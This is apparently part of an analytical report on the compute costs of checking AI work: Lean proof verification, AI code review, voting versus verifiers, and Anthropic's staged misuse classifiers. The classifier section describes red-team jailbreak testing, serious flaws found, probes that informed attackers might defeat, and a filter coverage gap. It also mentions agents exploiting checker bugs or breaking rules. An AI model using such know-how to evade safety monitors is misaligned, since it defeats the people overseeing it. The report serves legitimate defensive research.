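### Who pays for making a proof checkable

Lean checks take little compute because the writer has already done the harder work of making every step explicit. The Riemann proof doesn't show how much of the effort went into that work and how much into finding the argument. Fermat's Last Theorem is a better test because Andrew Wiles had already published a proof in 1995, which was 129 pages long and took months to verify by hand. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude rewrote a known proof in Lean over 11 days, working largely on its own. The Lean version needed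 about 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines, about 10.5 million of which were not generated boilerplate, according to Anthropic. By the same method as before, writing those 10.5 million lines once would cost at least $6,300.

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human proof, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) explains. For Wiles's proof, it would be about 2,500 at 40 lines to a page. That exaggerates the work of translation, because Wiles could cite decades of earlier results, while the Lean version had to prove those missing from Mathlib. The original Riemann proof has the same problem. Jay reports that its final argument needs only 6.6% of the code and that most of the rest develops background theory.

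Whether this work counts as evaluation depends on its purpose. Claude rewrote the Fermat proof to have a computer check a known result, so all 11 days count as evaluation compute. Counting only the kernel's running time would understate that compute by a factor of thousands. Alpöge released the Riemann proof only in Lean, so writing it is better counted as generation.

Extra work on a proof can also reduce the cost of checking it later. Sernau said he expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications that spanned multiple files, and then repackaged the result. Some parts needed new arguments. Claude wrote all the code. If the estimates above are right, each later compile costs about $200 less, which matters for a proof that many people want to check themselves.

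Writing formal proofs quickly became easier during 2026. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, recalls that in February having a model formalise a paper was far from trivial and produced very poor code. He and a collaborator still had two of their papers in Lean within a month, and by November the process was much easier and the code much better. About ten hours of classes had taught him enough Lean to confirm that the models had formalised his papers correctly. A person still needs to do this reading, because the kernel doesn't check whether a theorem is the one its author intended.

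### What a Lean check leaves open

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four things to establish before trusting a Lean proof written by AI. The formal statement has to match the intended theorem, the code has to compile, it has to prove that statement, and the proof must not exploit a bug in the kernel. Computers can check most of these, but a person usually has to judge whether the formal statement matches the theorem.

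Buzzard points out, for example, that a natural way to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is false. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this statement, which would at least reveal the mistake. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous because its proof compiles normally. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 papers with Lean code. In about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

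The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to read because Mathlib already contained a definition that experts had examined. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that two of the 175,187 files hold the whole claim. Two independent tools then confirmed that the proof establishes exactly that statement. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean, is much harder to read. It relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The time needed to read a statement therefore depends on how much of the subject Mathlib covers, and more compute for the kernel doesn't shorten it.

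Kernel bugs became a practical worry in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit one unprompted, but he still wanted a more trustworthy checker. His checker, con-leche, has a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. It was also the fastest checker in the table, so the extra assurance did not make each check slower.

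A valid Lean proof may explain very little. The second draft of Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove in ordinary mathematical terms. The Lean check is enough for a developer that only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to use the proof's ideas elsewhere still has to do most of the work of understanding them.

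### AI code review

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which colleagues review before merging. Tests can catch some errors, but few projects have anything like a Lean statement of what the program should do, so reviewers have to work out what the code is meant to do as well as look for mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic now use language models to review nearly all of their pull requests.

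In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that reviewing code can take less compute than writing it. The writer may have to search widely for a correct change, while a reviewer can reject a faulty one by testing a few likely faults. The researchers gave OpenAI's code reviewer different amounts of compute and measured how many known serious bugs it found. It caught a large share with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, and further compute mostly reduced false alarms. They don't give a single figure for that fraction, so the overhead of review can't be calculated from their results.

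This evidence has two limits. People had already confirmed every bug in the test, so the test can't measure how much compute a reviewer needs to find bugs that everyone missed. The reviewer's performance also fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code as its compute was reduced, so a reviewer with little compute is weaker on the kind of code that developers increasingly produce.

Anthropic offers a more expensive kind of review, in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest. A review costs $15 to $25 and takes about 20 minutes on average, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. A project can also choose to run a new review each time a programmer updates the pull request, which multiplies the cost by the number of updates, according to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude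 Code*.

Neither company says what the reviewed changes cost to write, so a comparison needs an example. Suppose an agent works in 60 steps, writes 60,000 tokens, reads 150,000 new ones and rereads an average of 80,000 from its cache at each step. At the list prices of Claude Fable 5.2, with cached tokens at Anthropic's usual 10% of the input price, that costs

$2.40 (writing) + $1.20 (new reading) + $3.84 (cached reading) = $7.44.

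A $20 review then adds about 270% to the cost of the change. For a task that needs ten times as many tokens, the change costs $74, and a $25 review adds 34%. A thorough review is easier to justify for large changes, and Anthropic's results support this. Its reviews found an average of 7.5 issues in pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and 0.5 in those with fewer than 50. If the larger reviews cost $25 and the smaller ones $15, finding each issue costs about $3 in large changes and $30 in small ones.

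A small change can still do great damage. Anthropic's reviewer once flagged a one-line edit that would have stopped users logging in to a service, and the engineer said they would not have noticed it. Catching one such error could save enough to cover the cost of hundreds of reviews, so exempting short changes from review would save money at some risk.

For OpenAI, the main constraint on review is the engineers' attention. Trębacz and colleagues value a comment as

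P(correct) × saving − cost of checking it − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a comment is 80% likely to be right, takes $10 of an engineer's time to check, and costs another $20 if it is wrong. If it would save $50 when right, it is worth (0.8 × $50) − $10 − (0.2 × $20) = $26. If it only points out a typo worth $2, it is worth about −$12. The formula doesn't include compute, but it explains why OpenAI lets its reviewer miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. During training, catching bugs matters more than avoiding false alarms, because a false alarm doesn't interrupt anyone. Trębacz and colleagues advise against using one model for both training and reviewing engineers' code.

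A pull request with no comments may therefore still contain bugs that the reviewer suspected but did not report. OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that its coding agent writes alone, and 46% of those comments lead to a change. Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. These figures show the comments are useful, but neither company reports how many serious bugs its reviewer fails to report. OpenAI also uses the same underlying model to write and review code, so the writer and reviewer may share blind spots that more compute would not remove. Trębacz and colleagues warn engineers not to treat a clean review as a guarantee, and at Anthropic a person still decides whether to approve a change.

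## Spending a fixed budget on one question: more attempts or more checking

A reviewer usually has one proof or program to judge. But when a model can answer the same question many times, a developer could use the checking compute for more attempts instead. Researchers have directly measured the best split between attempts and checking, mostly on maths and science questions with known answers.

The simplest way to use many attempts is majority voting, or self-consistency, which keeps the most common final answer. This works when correct attempts agree and wrong ones differ, but it fails when the model makes one mistake more often than it gets the right answer. In best-of-N selection, a verifier scores each of N attempts and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. A good verifier can find a correct answer that only one attempt in fifty reached.

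A model's attempts often include a correct answer that majority voting doesn't select. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that majority voting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, levels off near 43% accuracy on 128 competition maths problems. With enough attempts, the same model produces at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems.

### Voting against a verifier at equal compute

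*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared majority voting with best-of-N selection by a generative verifier, a language model that reasons through a solution before judging whether it is correct. The verifier can check each solution several times, and the system averages its verdicts into a score. In each test the same model wrote the solutions and checked them.

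If the model writes S solutions and checks each one V times, and a check takes c times as much compute as a solution, the total compute is

C = S(1 + cV).

Voting uses no checks, so V = 0. The two smallest models had extra training as verifiers, and for them c was 2, because the researchers allowed 2,048 tokens for a check and 1,024 for a solution. For the larger models, c was 1. With c = 2 and 32 checks per solution, each solution and its checks take 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 units of compute, so four checked solutions take the same compute as 260 votes.

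Earlier comparisons gave both methods the same number of solutions, which made verification look efficient. When Singhi and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, verification matched voting with a quarter as many solutions but used eight times as much compute. The table shows all their tests, with compute as a multiple of what voting used. AIME is a harder maths competition, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

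| Model | Questions | Compute to match voting | Best gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier | MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier | AIME 2024 | 16 times | almost double | 256 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained verifier | MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPQA | — | 2.5% | 256 times |
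| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |

According to the paper's abstract, matching voting with a verifier takes up to 8 times the compute, but two of the tests needed more. However, voting with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so a developer with compute left over after that loses nothing by trying a verifier.

Most of the gains were small. The test sets were also small, with 128 MATH problems and 64 GPQA questions, so gains of 1.7% and 2.5% amount to about two questions each. Verification helped more on hard problems, improving on voting by up to 30% in relative terms on the most difficult level of MATH.

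The quality of the verifier also mattered. After the extra training, Llama-3.1-8B needed up to 16 times less compute to reach a given accuracy. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and better verifiers have probably lowered the break-even point since then.

### How the checking share grows with the budget

Singhi and colleagues also worked out how best to divide a compute budget, C, between solutions and checks. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the budget, a developer should therefore generate 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one 2.5 times as often. The exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B.

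Checking's share of the compute rises with the budget, even though the number of solutions grows faster than the number of checks per solution. Every solution gets V checks, so checking takes cV times as much compute as generating, however many solutions there are. Its share of the total is therefore cV/(1 + cV). This share increases with V, which grows with the budget. The next table assumes that the best policy at the starting budget is one check per solution. Its last row applies the Llama-3.1-8B exponent to a hypothetical verifier whose checks each take a tenth as much compute as a solution.

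| Model | c | Share at the starting budget | At 10 times the budget | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 67% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2 | 67% | 81% | 90% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Hypothetical cheap verifier | 0.1 | 9% | 20% | 38% |

The direction of these figures is more reliable than their size. The researchers fitted the two exponents separately, and together they don't always use the whole budget. A developer that starts with one check per solution and follows the Llama-3.1-8B exponents would use only 7.3 times as much compute when its budget grows tenfold. The shares also apply only to a developer that has already decided to use a generative verifier, which is usually the wrong decision on small budgets.

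### Scoring models that need little compute

A verifier that outputs only a score avoids most of this computation. It gives the same solution the same score every time, so there is no reason to run it twice, and its share of the budget stays the same as the budget grows.

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a scoring model with 1.5 billion parameters to judge solutions from a model with 32 billion. Generating 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem took 2.0 × 10^16 operations on average, and scoring them added 2.0%. This was less than the 4.7% ratio of the models' sizes because the scoring model read only each solution's final write-up, not the reasoning before it. Checking each solution once with Heimdall, a generative verifier as large as the solver, added about 155%. The gap was wider in chip time, with scoring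 taking 1.7 seconds, generation 24 minutes, and two Heimdall checks of each solution 57 minutes.

Picking the highest-scoring of 32 solutions was less accurate on AIME 2025 (60.8%) than voting (66.6%). The more solutions there are, the more likely it is that a wrong one scores very well. Weighted voting makes such a solution less likely to be chosen, because it adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer. If three solutions give the answer 12 with scores of 0.6 each and one gives 15 with a score of 0.95, then 12 wins by 1.8 to 0.95. Weighted voting reached 68.8%, and a variant that penalises answers with few supporters reached 69.1%.

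That is a good use of compute, because 2% of the compute for 32 solutions would generate only two-thirds of another solution. Generative verification overtook this method on large budgets. With two checks per solution, it pulled ahead at 2.2 × 10^16 operations, enough to generate about 35 solutions without checking them.

### How false acceptances limit extra attempts

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time. A verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the system submits one of the accepted answers at random. Out of 100 attempts, the verifier accepts about 9 correct answers and 9 wrong ones. The submitted answer will be right at most half the time, however many attempts the model makes.

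Iyengar derives the general formula. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, t the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The chance that it accepts a given attempt is then s = tp + f(1 − p), and after N attempts the system submits a correct answer with probability

(tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the ceiling. The second is the chance that the verifier has accepted anything, which approaches 1 as N grows.

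| Attempts | At least one is correct | Submitted answer is correct, f = 10% | Submitted answer is correct, f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 4 | 34% | 27% | 31% |
| 16 | 81% | 48% | 74% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 50% | 91% |

With the weaker verifier, going from 16 attempts to 64 adds 2 points. Cutting false acceptances to 1% at 16 attempts adds 26.

Checking every answer twice, and requiring both checks to accept it, reduces the number of wrong answers that get through. If the errors are independent, both checks accept 81% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones. Suppose a check takes as much compute as an attempt. A budget of 6 units then covers three attempts with one check each, which succeed 22% of the time, or two attempts with two checks each, which succeed 15% of the time. With 96 units, the second check raises success from 50% to 86%. This is one reason the best number of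 checks per answer grows with the budget.

In practice, verifiers tend to repeat their errors. Iyengar examined verdicts from eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to maths problems. In a third of cases, at least six judges accepted the wrong answer. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and final accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, where the judges' errors overlapped less, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and added 4.8 percentage points to final accuracy with 64 attempts.

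Extra attempts also help less than the example suggests, because questions vary in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers MATH problems correctly in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. In fact they do so 61% of the time, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

### No fixed rule works everywhere

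Iyengar used the formula to build a planner called SPLIT. A developer runs its models and verifier on a pilot set of tasks with known answers. SPLIT uses the results to estimate how often each model succeeds and how often the verifier errs, then chooses the models, the number of attempts and the amount of checking for new tasks. Iyengar compared SPLIT with simple rules on seven benchmarks in maths, science and programming. The table shows the largest loss for each rule in the main comparisons, in percentage points below the best choice in hindsight.

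| Fixed rule | Largest loss | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the model with the best accuracy for its cost | 20.7 | MATH |
| Divide attempts equally among models | 16.7 | MATH |
| Always use the strongest model | 12.7 | MATH |
| Follow the exponents of Singhi and colleagues | 12.0 | MATH |
| Always use nine judge calls per answer | 3.8 | GPQA |
| Never use a verifier | 3.6 | SWE-bench Verified |
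| Always use the same acceptance threshold | 2.6 | SWE-bench Verified |
| Always use one judge call per answer | 2.6 | GPQA |

The four largest losses come mainly from choosing the wrong model to generate answers. Small budgets, for example, did not cover even one run of the strongest model, so the rule that relied on it submitted nothing. The rule that used exponents from Singhi and colleagues lost 12 points because of its choice of model, which Iyengar had added and they had never proposed. When that rule only had to decide how many judge calls to make, it lost 0.05 points on maths and 1.2 on GPQA. Bad decisions about checking alone led to losses of about 2.6 to 3.8 points.

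SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best choice on every benchmark, but only if the developer picks the right version. One version lost 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison also leaves out the compute for the pilot, typically 32 attempts per task.

In the programming results, the right amount of checking depended on the number of attempts. With a single attempt per problem, a verifier with a fixed threshold lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct work when there was no other attempt to submit. SPLIT used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

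### Deciding which attempts to check

A system can also choose between generating and checking as it goes along. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies the case in which a scoring model ranks every attempt and a compute-intensive verifier gives the final verdict. If the system knows how likely an attempt with a given score is to be correct, its best policy is to check an attempt when the chance that it is correct, multiplied by the expected compute for starting the search again, exceeds the compute needed for the check.

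Suppose an attempt takes 1 unit of compute, including scoring it, and a check takes 10. One attempt in ten scores high and has a 50% chance of being correct. The others have a 2% chance. Checking only the high scorers takes 40 units on average to find a correct answer, and half of that goes to checks. Checking everything takes 162 units, 91% of it for checks. If a check took only 0.1 units, checking everything would use less compute than checking only the high scorers, and checks would account for 9% of the total.

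These probabilities are rarely known, so Dughmi and colleagues designed an algorithm, ADAP, that doesn't need them. It generates a small pool of attempts, checks those with the highest scores, and repeats this on a larger scale until the verifier accepts one. In their main tests, the fixed policy that solved every problem with the least compute used 2.9 times as much as ADAP on maths and 5.5 times as much on programming. With the average amount of compute ADAP used, the best fixed policy succeeded in only 74% of maths trials and 88% of programming trials.

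Verifier checks made up 85% of the budget ADAP used on maths and 81% on programming. A policy with perfect hindsight would have used 77% on checks for maths and 48% for programming, so knowing which attempts to check can reduce both the total used and the share that goes to checking. All four shares depend on the researchers' assumption that a check uses ten times as much of the budget as an attempt. They also assumed that the verifier is always right, and left out problems that no attempt had solved, which were more than half of the maths set.

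Similar savings are possible within a single solution. Qu (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, concentrated checks on the steps where the next move was least clear. This method was more accurate on MATH than voting or best-of-N selection, with 44% fewer calls to the verifier. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Solve-Detect-Verify*, trained a verifier that switches between quick and careful checking. It outperformed a competing 32-billion-parameter model while using about 2.3 times less compute.

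### When checking is worth buying

Checking helps little when voting already gets nearly every question right. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study from Meta, had an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, answer questions about long videos eight times each. A second model then watched the video and chose among the answers. On a benchmark where voting reached 91%, both strong verifiers did worse than voting, GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.6 points and Muse Spark 1.1 by 3.3. No verifier in the study beat voting when voting was more than about 87% accurate.

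Below that level, only strong verifiers helped, and not on every benchmark. On the hardest benchmark, voting scored 59% and using GPT-5.6 Sol as the verifier raised this to 62%, though for 79% of the questions, at least one of the eight answers was right. The four weaker verifiers in the same comparison did worse than voting.

Selecting among a weaker model's attempts can raise accuracy a lot and still be worse than using the stronger model from the start. On a third benchmark, accuracy rose from 79% to 87% when Muse Spark chose among eight attempts, but Muse Spark did about a point better when it answered the questions itself without seeing the attempts. The study recommends measuring both voting and the verifier's own answers on a sample of labelled questions before spending compute on selection. It did not count tokens, so its results don't show how much compute this would save.

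The budget can also go towards more reasoning in the first attempt. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) found that checking only selected answers was the best way to improve a finished attempt, but that a longer first attempt was more efficient on maths. When several attempts already exist and give different answers, *ReSolve* (2026) suggests having the model read and extend them, since a vote discards their reasoning.

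Voting also needs answers that a program can match. Two correct proofs rarely use the same words, and two correct programs can look entirely different, so choosing between them requires some form of checking. How well checking works depends heavily on how the compute is used. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), repeatedly judging each proof as a whole rejected 41% of wrong proofs at about 128,000 tokens per proof. A method that breaks a proof into parts, proposes specific errors and then tests each one rejected 86% with the same number of tokens. Both methods were set to wrongly reject no more than 5% of correct proofs.

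The case for checking is therefore strongest when the model sometimes produces a correct answer, but voting isn't possible or has levelled off well below the accuracy the developer needs. The verifier should also be stronger than the generator or make different mistakes. A scoring model that adds about 2% to compute is worth trying even when these conditions are only partly met. When the budget is small and the verifier uses as much compute as the generator, more attempts are usually the better choice.

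### Why oversight may be different

In oversight, a developer wants to know whether a model has behaved acceptably, and extra attempts often can't replace a check. If an agent has already deleted a customer's files, generating 31 other actions and taking a vote won't restore them. Checking looked like an inefficient use of compute in these experiments because it was compared with voting, so the experiments may understate how much checking oversight needs.

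They may also overstate how well the checks would work. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested a system that rewrites an answer as a series of steps and has language models judge each one. It accepted answers in 35% of attempts on GPQA, and 87.6% of these matched the answer key. On the 35% of questions with the most agreement, voting with about the same number of output tokens was right 82.9% of the time. The difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −8 to +19 points.

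Other language models then audited the reasoning behind the accepted answers. They approved only 61% to 68% of it, and in 25 of 105 cases the main auditor rejected the reasoning although the answer was correct. No person reviewed the audits, and the auditors received shortened versions of the steps, so the true rate of bad reasoning is unknown. But checking against an answer key can't detect bad reasoning behind a correct answer, and that may be the fault that matters for oversight, for example when an agent gets the right result by breaking a rule.

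The methods for choosing a split also depend on known answers, which Singhi and colleagues needed to fit their exponents and Iyengar's planner needs for its pilot. A developer can stage and label examples of misbehaviour, but it has no labels for real cases that nobody noticed.

A split that works for one model may also fail for its successor. Iyengar found that tests designed to catch faulty programs passed 1.5% of the incorrect ones from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. These were ordinary mistakes, and a model trying to avoid detection could do more damage. For verifiers that output a score, resetting the acceptance threshold for the stronger model removed the effect, but finding the new threshold requires answers that someone has labelled right or wrong.

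## Anthropic's misuse classifiers: from about 24% extra compute to about 1%

Some oversight needs very little compute. Between early 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic cut the compute for one safeguard by a factor of more than twenty and improved its test results. The safeguard blocks conversations that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic already trains Claude to refuse to give such help, but some prompts, known as jailbreaks, get around this training. The most worrying are universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every dangerous question in a field.

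### Separate classifiers for prompts and answers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the classifiers. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden topics, used language models to generate training examples from it, and trained two classifiers on those examples. One classifier read the user's prompt, and the other read the answer as Claude wrote it and could stop it partway through.

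In the prototype, each of the two classifiers was as large as the model they protected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype and found no universal jailbreak, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku for both classifiers and a much longer list of harmless topics. It blocked 95% of automated attacks on chemical-weapons questions, compared with 14% for Claude alone. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute used.

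That overhead is an estimate from list prices. In a sample of real traffic, Claude read 19,323 tokens per exchange on average and wrote 607. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and Claude 3.5 Haiku cost $0.80 per million read. For a million exchanges, that gives

Claude: 19,323 × $3 + 607 × $15 = $67,074

classifiers: (19,323 + 607) × $0.80 = $15,944

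The ratio is 23.8%, almost exactly the published figure. By the same method, the prototype's overhead would have been 89%. Reading the prompt accounts for 97% of the classifiers' compute, so that was the obvious place to reduce it.

### Reusing the guarded model's computation

A separate classifier repeats much of the computation that Claude already does when it reads a prompt. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to avoid this. It estimates that filtering Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to compute, then tests less compute-intensive monitors on prompts about biological weapons, using the older Claude 3 Sonnet family.

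A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and one method retrains a copy of the last layer to detect misuse. The copy takes the output of the earlier layers as its input, so it adds only one layer's worth of compute. It did slightly better than a separate classifier that required about 25% extra compute. Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear improvement.

The other method uses probes. A simple probe multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a learned weight and adds the results to score each token. Averaging these scores over a long prompt can hide a short dangerous passage. If 200 tokens out of 20,000 score 0.9 and the rest score 0.01, the average is only about 0.02. The researchers therefore used a moving average, in which each new value is half the current token's score plus half the previous value, and kept its highest value, which is about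 0.9 in this example.

| Monitor | Overhead | Overhead of a separate classifier that performs about as well |
|---|---|---|
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | 25% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | between 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about biological harm | 3% | between 2% and 9% |
| Probe with a simple average | 0.1% | less than 0.6% |

The overhead figures are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. The tests used attacks that people had designed against other classifiers. The researchers acknowledge that someone who knew about the probe might find it easier to defeat.

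### The January 2026 system

The first version judged prompts and answers separately, so it could miss answers that looked harmless without the prompts that produced them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads both sides of the conversation. Testers found serious flaws about half as often, but the classifiers' compute rose by 50%. To reduce compute, the researchers then put a smaller classifier in front of the combined one to screen out harmless conversations, and finally replaced the smaller classifier with a probe.

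The final system, which they tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5, works as follows:

1. A probe reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and updates its score with each token.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the conversation continues without further checks. About 5.5% of traffic crosses the threshold.
3. A classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then reads the prompt and the answer so far.
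4. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and blocks the conversation if the result is too high.

Suppose positive scores indicate harm and the final threshold is zero. A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 combine to −0.25, so the conversation continues. The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms without annoying users. Combining the scores also improves detection, because a probe and a classifier share fewer errors than two separate classifiers do.

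For each design, Anthropic paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks. In the table, a flaw is serious if one method got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute (2025 design = 100) | Serious flaws found | Test queries | Flaws per million queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
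| Rebuilt 2025 design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both sides | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious flaw, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that the large cut in compute did not weaken the safeguard, but weaker evidence that the last step strengthened it. At the previous system's rate, 198,000 queries would have revealed 1.7 flaws on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. Anthropic had also changed the rewards and half of the questions since testing the first two designs. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with substantial effort and automated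 tools.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05% of queries, but the improvement is smaller when measured against the rebuilt 2025 design, which refused only 0.073%. Much of the fall probably came from setting stricter limits on false alarms. The final system refuses slightly more queries than the two before it, but still only one in 2,000.

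These results help only where the classifiers run. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports an 11-month gap in coverage.

### What a cascade costs

Let C₁ be the compute for running the first stage on all traffic, C₂ the compute for running the second stage on all traffic, and f the fraction that the first stage passes on. The first stage always runs, and the second runs on only a fraction f of the traffic, so the total is

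C = C₁ + fC₂.

This is less than C₂ whenever C₁/C₂ is less than 1 − f. For example, a first stage that uses a third as much compute as the second saves compute if it passes on less than two-thirds of the traffic.

In Anthropic's third system, the first classifier was about a third of the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With the second classifier's compute, C₂, set to 1, the total is 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Passing on half as much traffic would have cut the total by only 12%, so it was better to reduce the first stage's compute. A probe uses almost no compute, so when it passes on 5.5% of traffic, the total is about 0.055 × 1 = 0.055, roughly an eighth of the previous total. Both the 77% and the eightfold reduction agree with the figures reported by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues.

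The next table applies these figures to a hypothetical classifier that would have an overhead of 20% if it read everything.

| First stage | Traffic passed on | First-stage overhead | Second-stage overhead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | — | 20% | 20% |
| Classifier one-third the size | 10% | 6.7% | 2.0% | 8.7% |
| Probe | 5.5% | about 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The formula assumes that the conversations passed on are of average length. If they were three times as long, the probe system's overhead would be 3.3%. Long conversations also give a probe more chances to raise a false alarm, so a developer should measure f in tokens rather than conversations. The compute used by the probe itself also depends on how well it is engineered. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that scoring every token is practical only when the probe is part of the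 software that runs the model.

A cascade can also miss conversations that its second stage would have caught. If the first stage forwards 98% of dangerous conversations and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 93%. Attackers may look for prompts that fool only the weaker first stage, so Anthropic set that stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of its stored attacks.

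Google DeepMind has had similar results with its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade on prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The probe decides which prompts are clearly harmful or harmless, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the uncertain ones. The cascade made fewer errors than using Gemini 2.5 Flash on every prompt, with about one-fiftieth of the compute. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the formula implies that it passed on about 2% of prompts. However, the researchers report that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

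### The same classifier on a larger model

A separate classifier needs the same compute for a given conversation whichever model writes the answers, so its percentage overhead is smaller when that model is more expensive. Claude Opus 4 launched at $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, five times the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 2025 classifiers would have added an overhead of 4.8% to Opus 4 instead of 23.8%, with the same protection. Later Opus models were cheaper than Opus 4. Claude Fable 5 launched at twice the price of the Opus models then on sale, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Moving a classifier from one of those models to Fable 5 would therefore halve its percentage overhead.

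The 24% figure is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Anthropic gives the 1% figure for Claude Opus 4, a more expensive model. Improvements to the classifiers are enough to explain the whole drop, because the new system uses 3.5% as much compute as the 2025 design, and 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. If Anthropic had calculated both figures from list prices, the move to a more expensive model should have reduced the overhead further, to below 0.2%. Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at 1%, so the two percentages may not be strictly comparable.

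A developer could also keep the overhead constant and use a larger classifier as its models grow. Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers of five sizes and found the larger ones consistently harder to fool. A falling percentage may therefore mean that a developer has become more efficient, or only that it hasn't strengthened its classifier to match a more capable model.

### Why an agent's work is harder to judge

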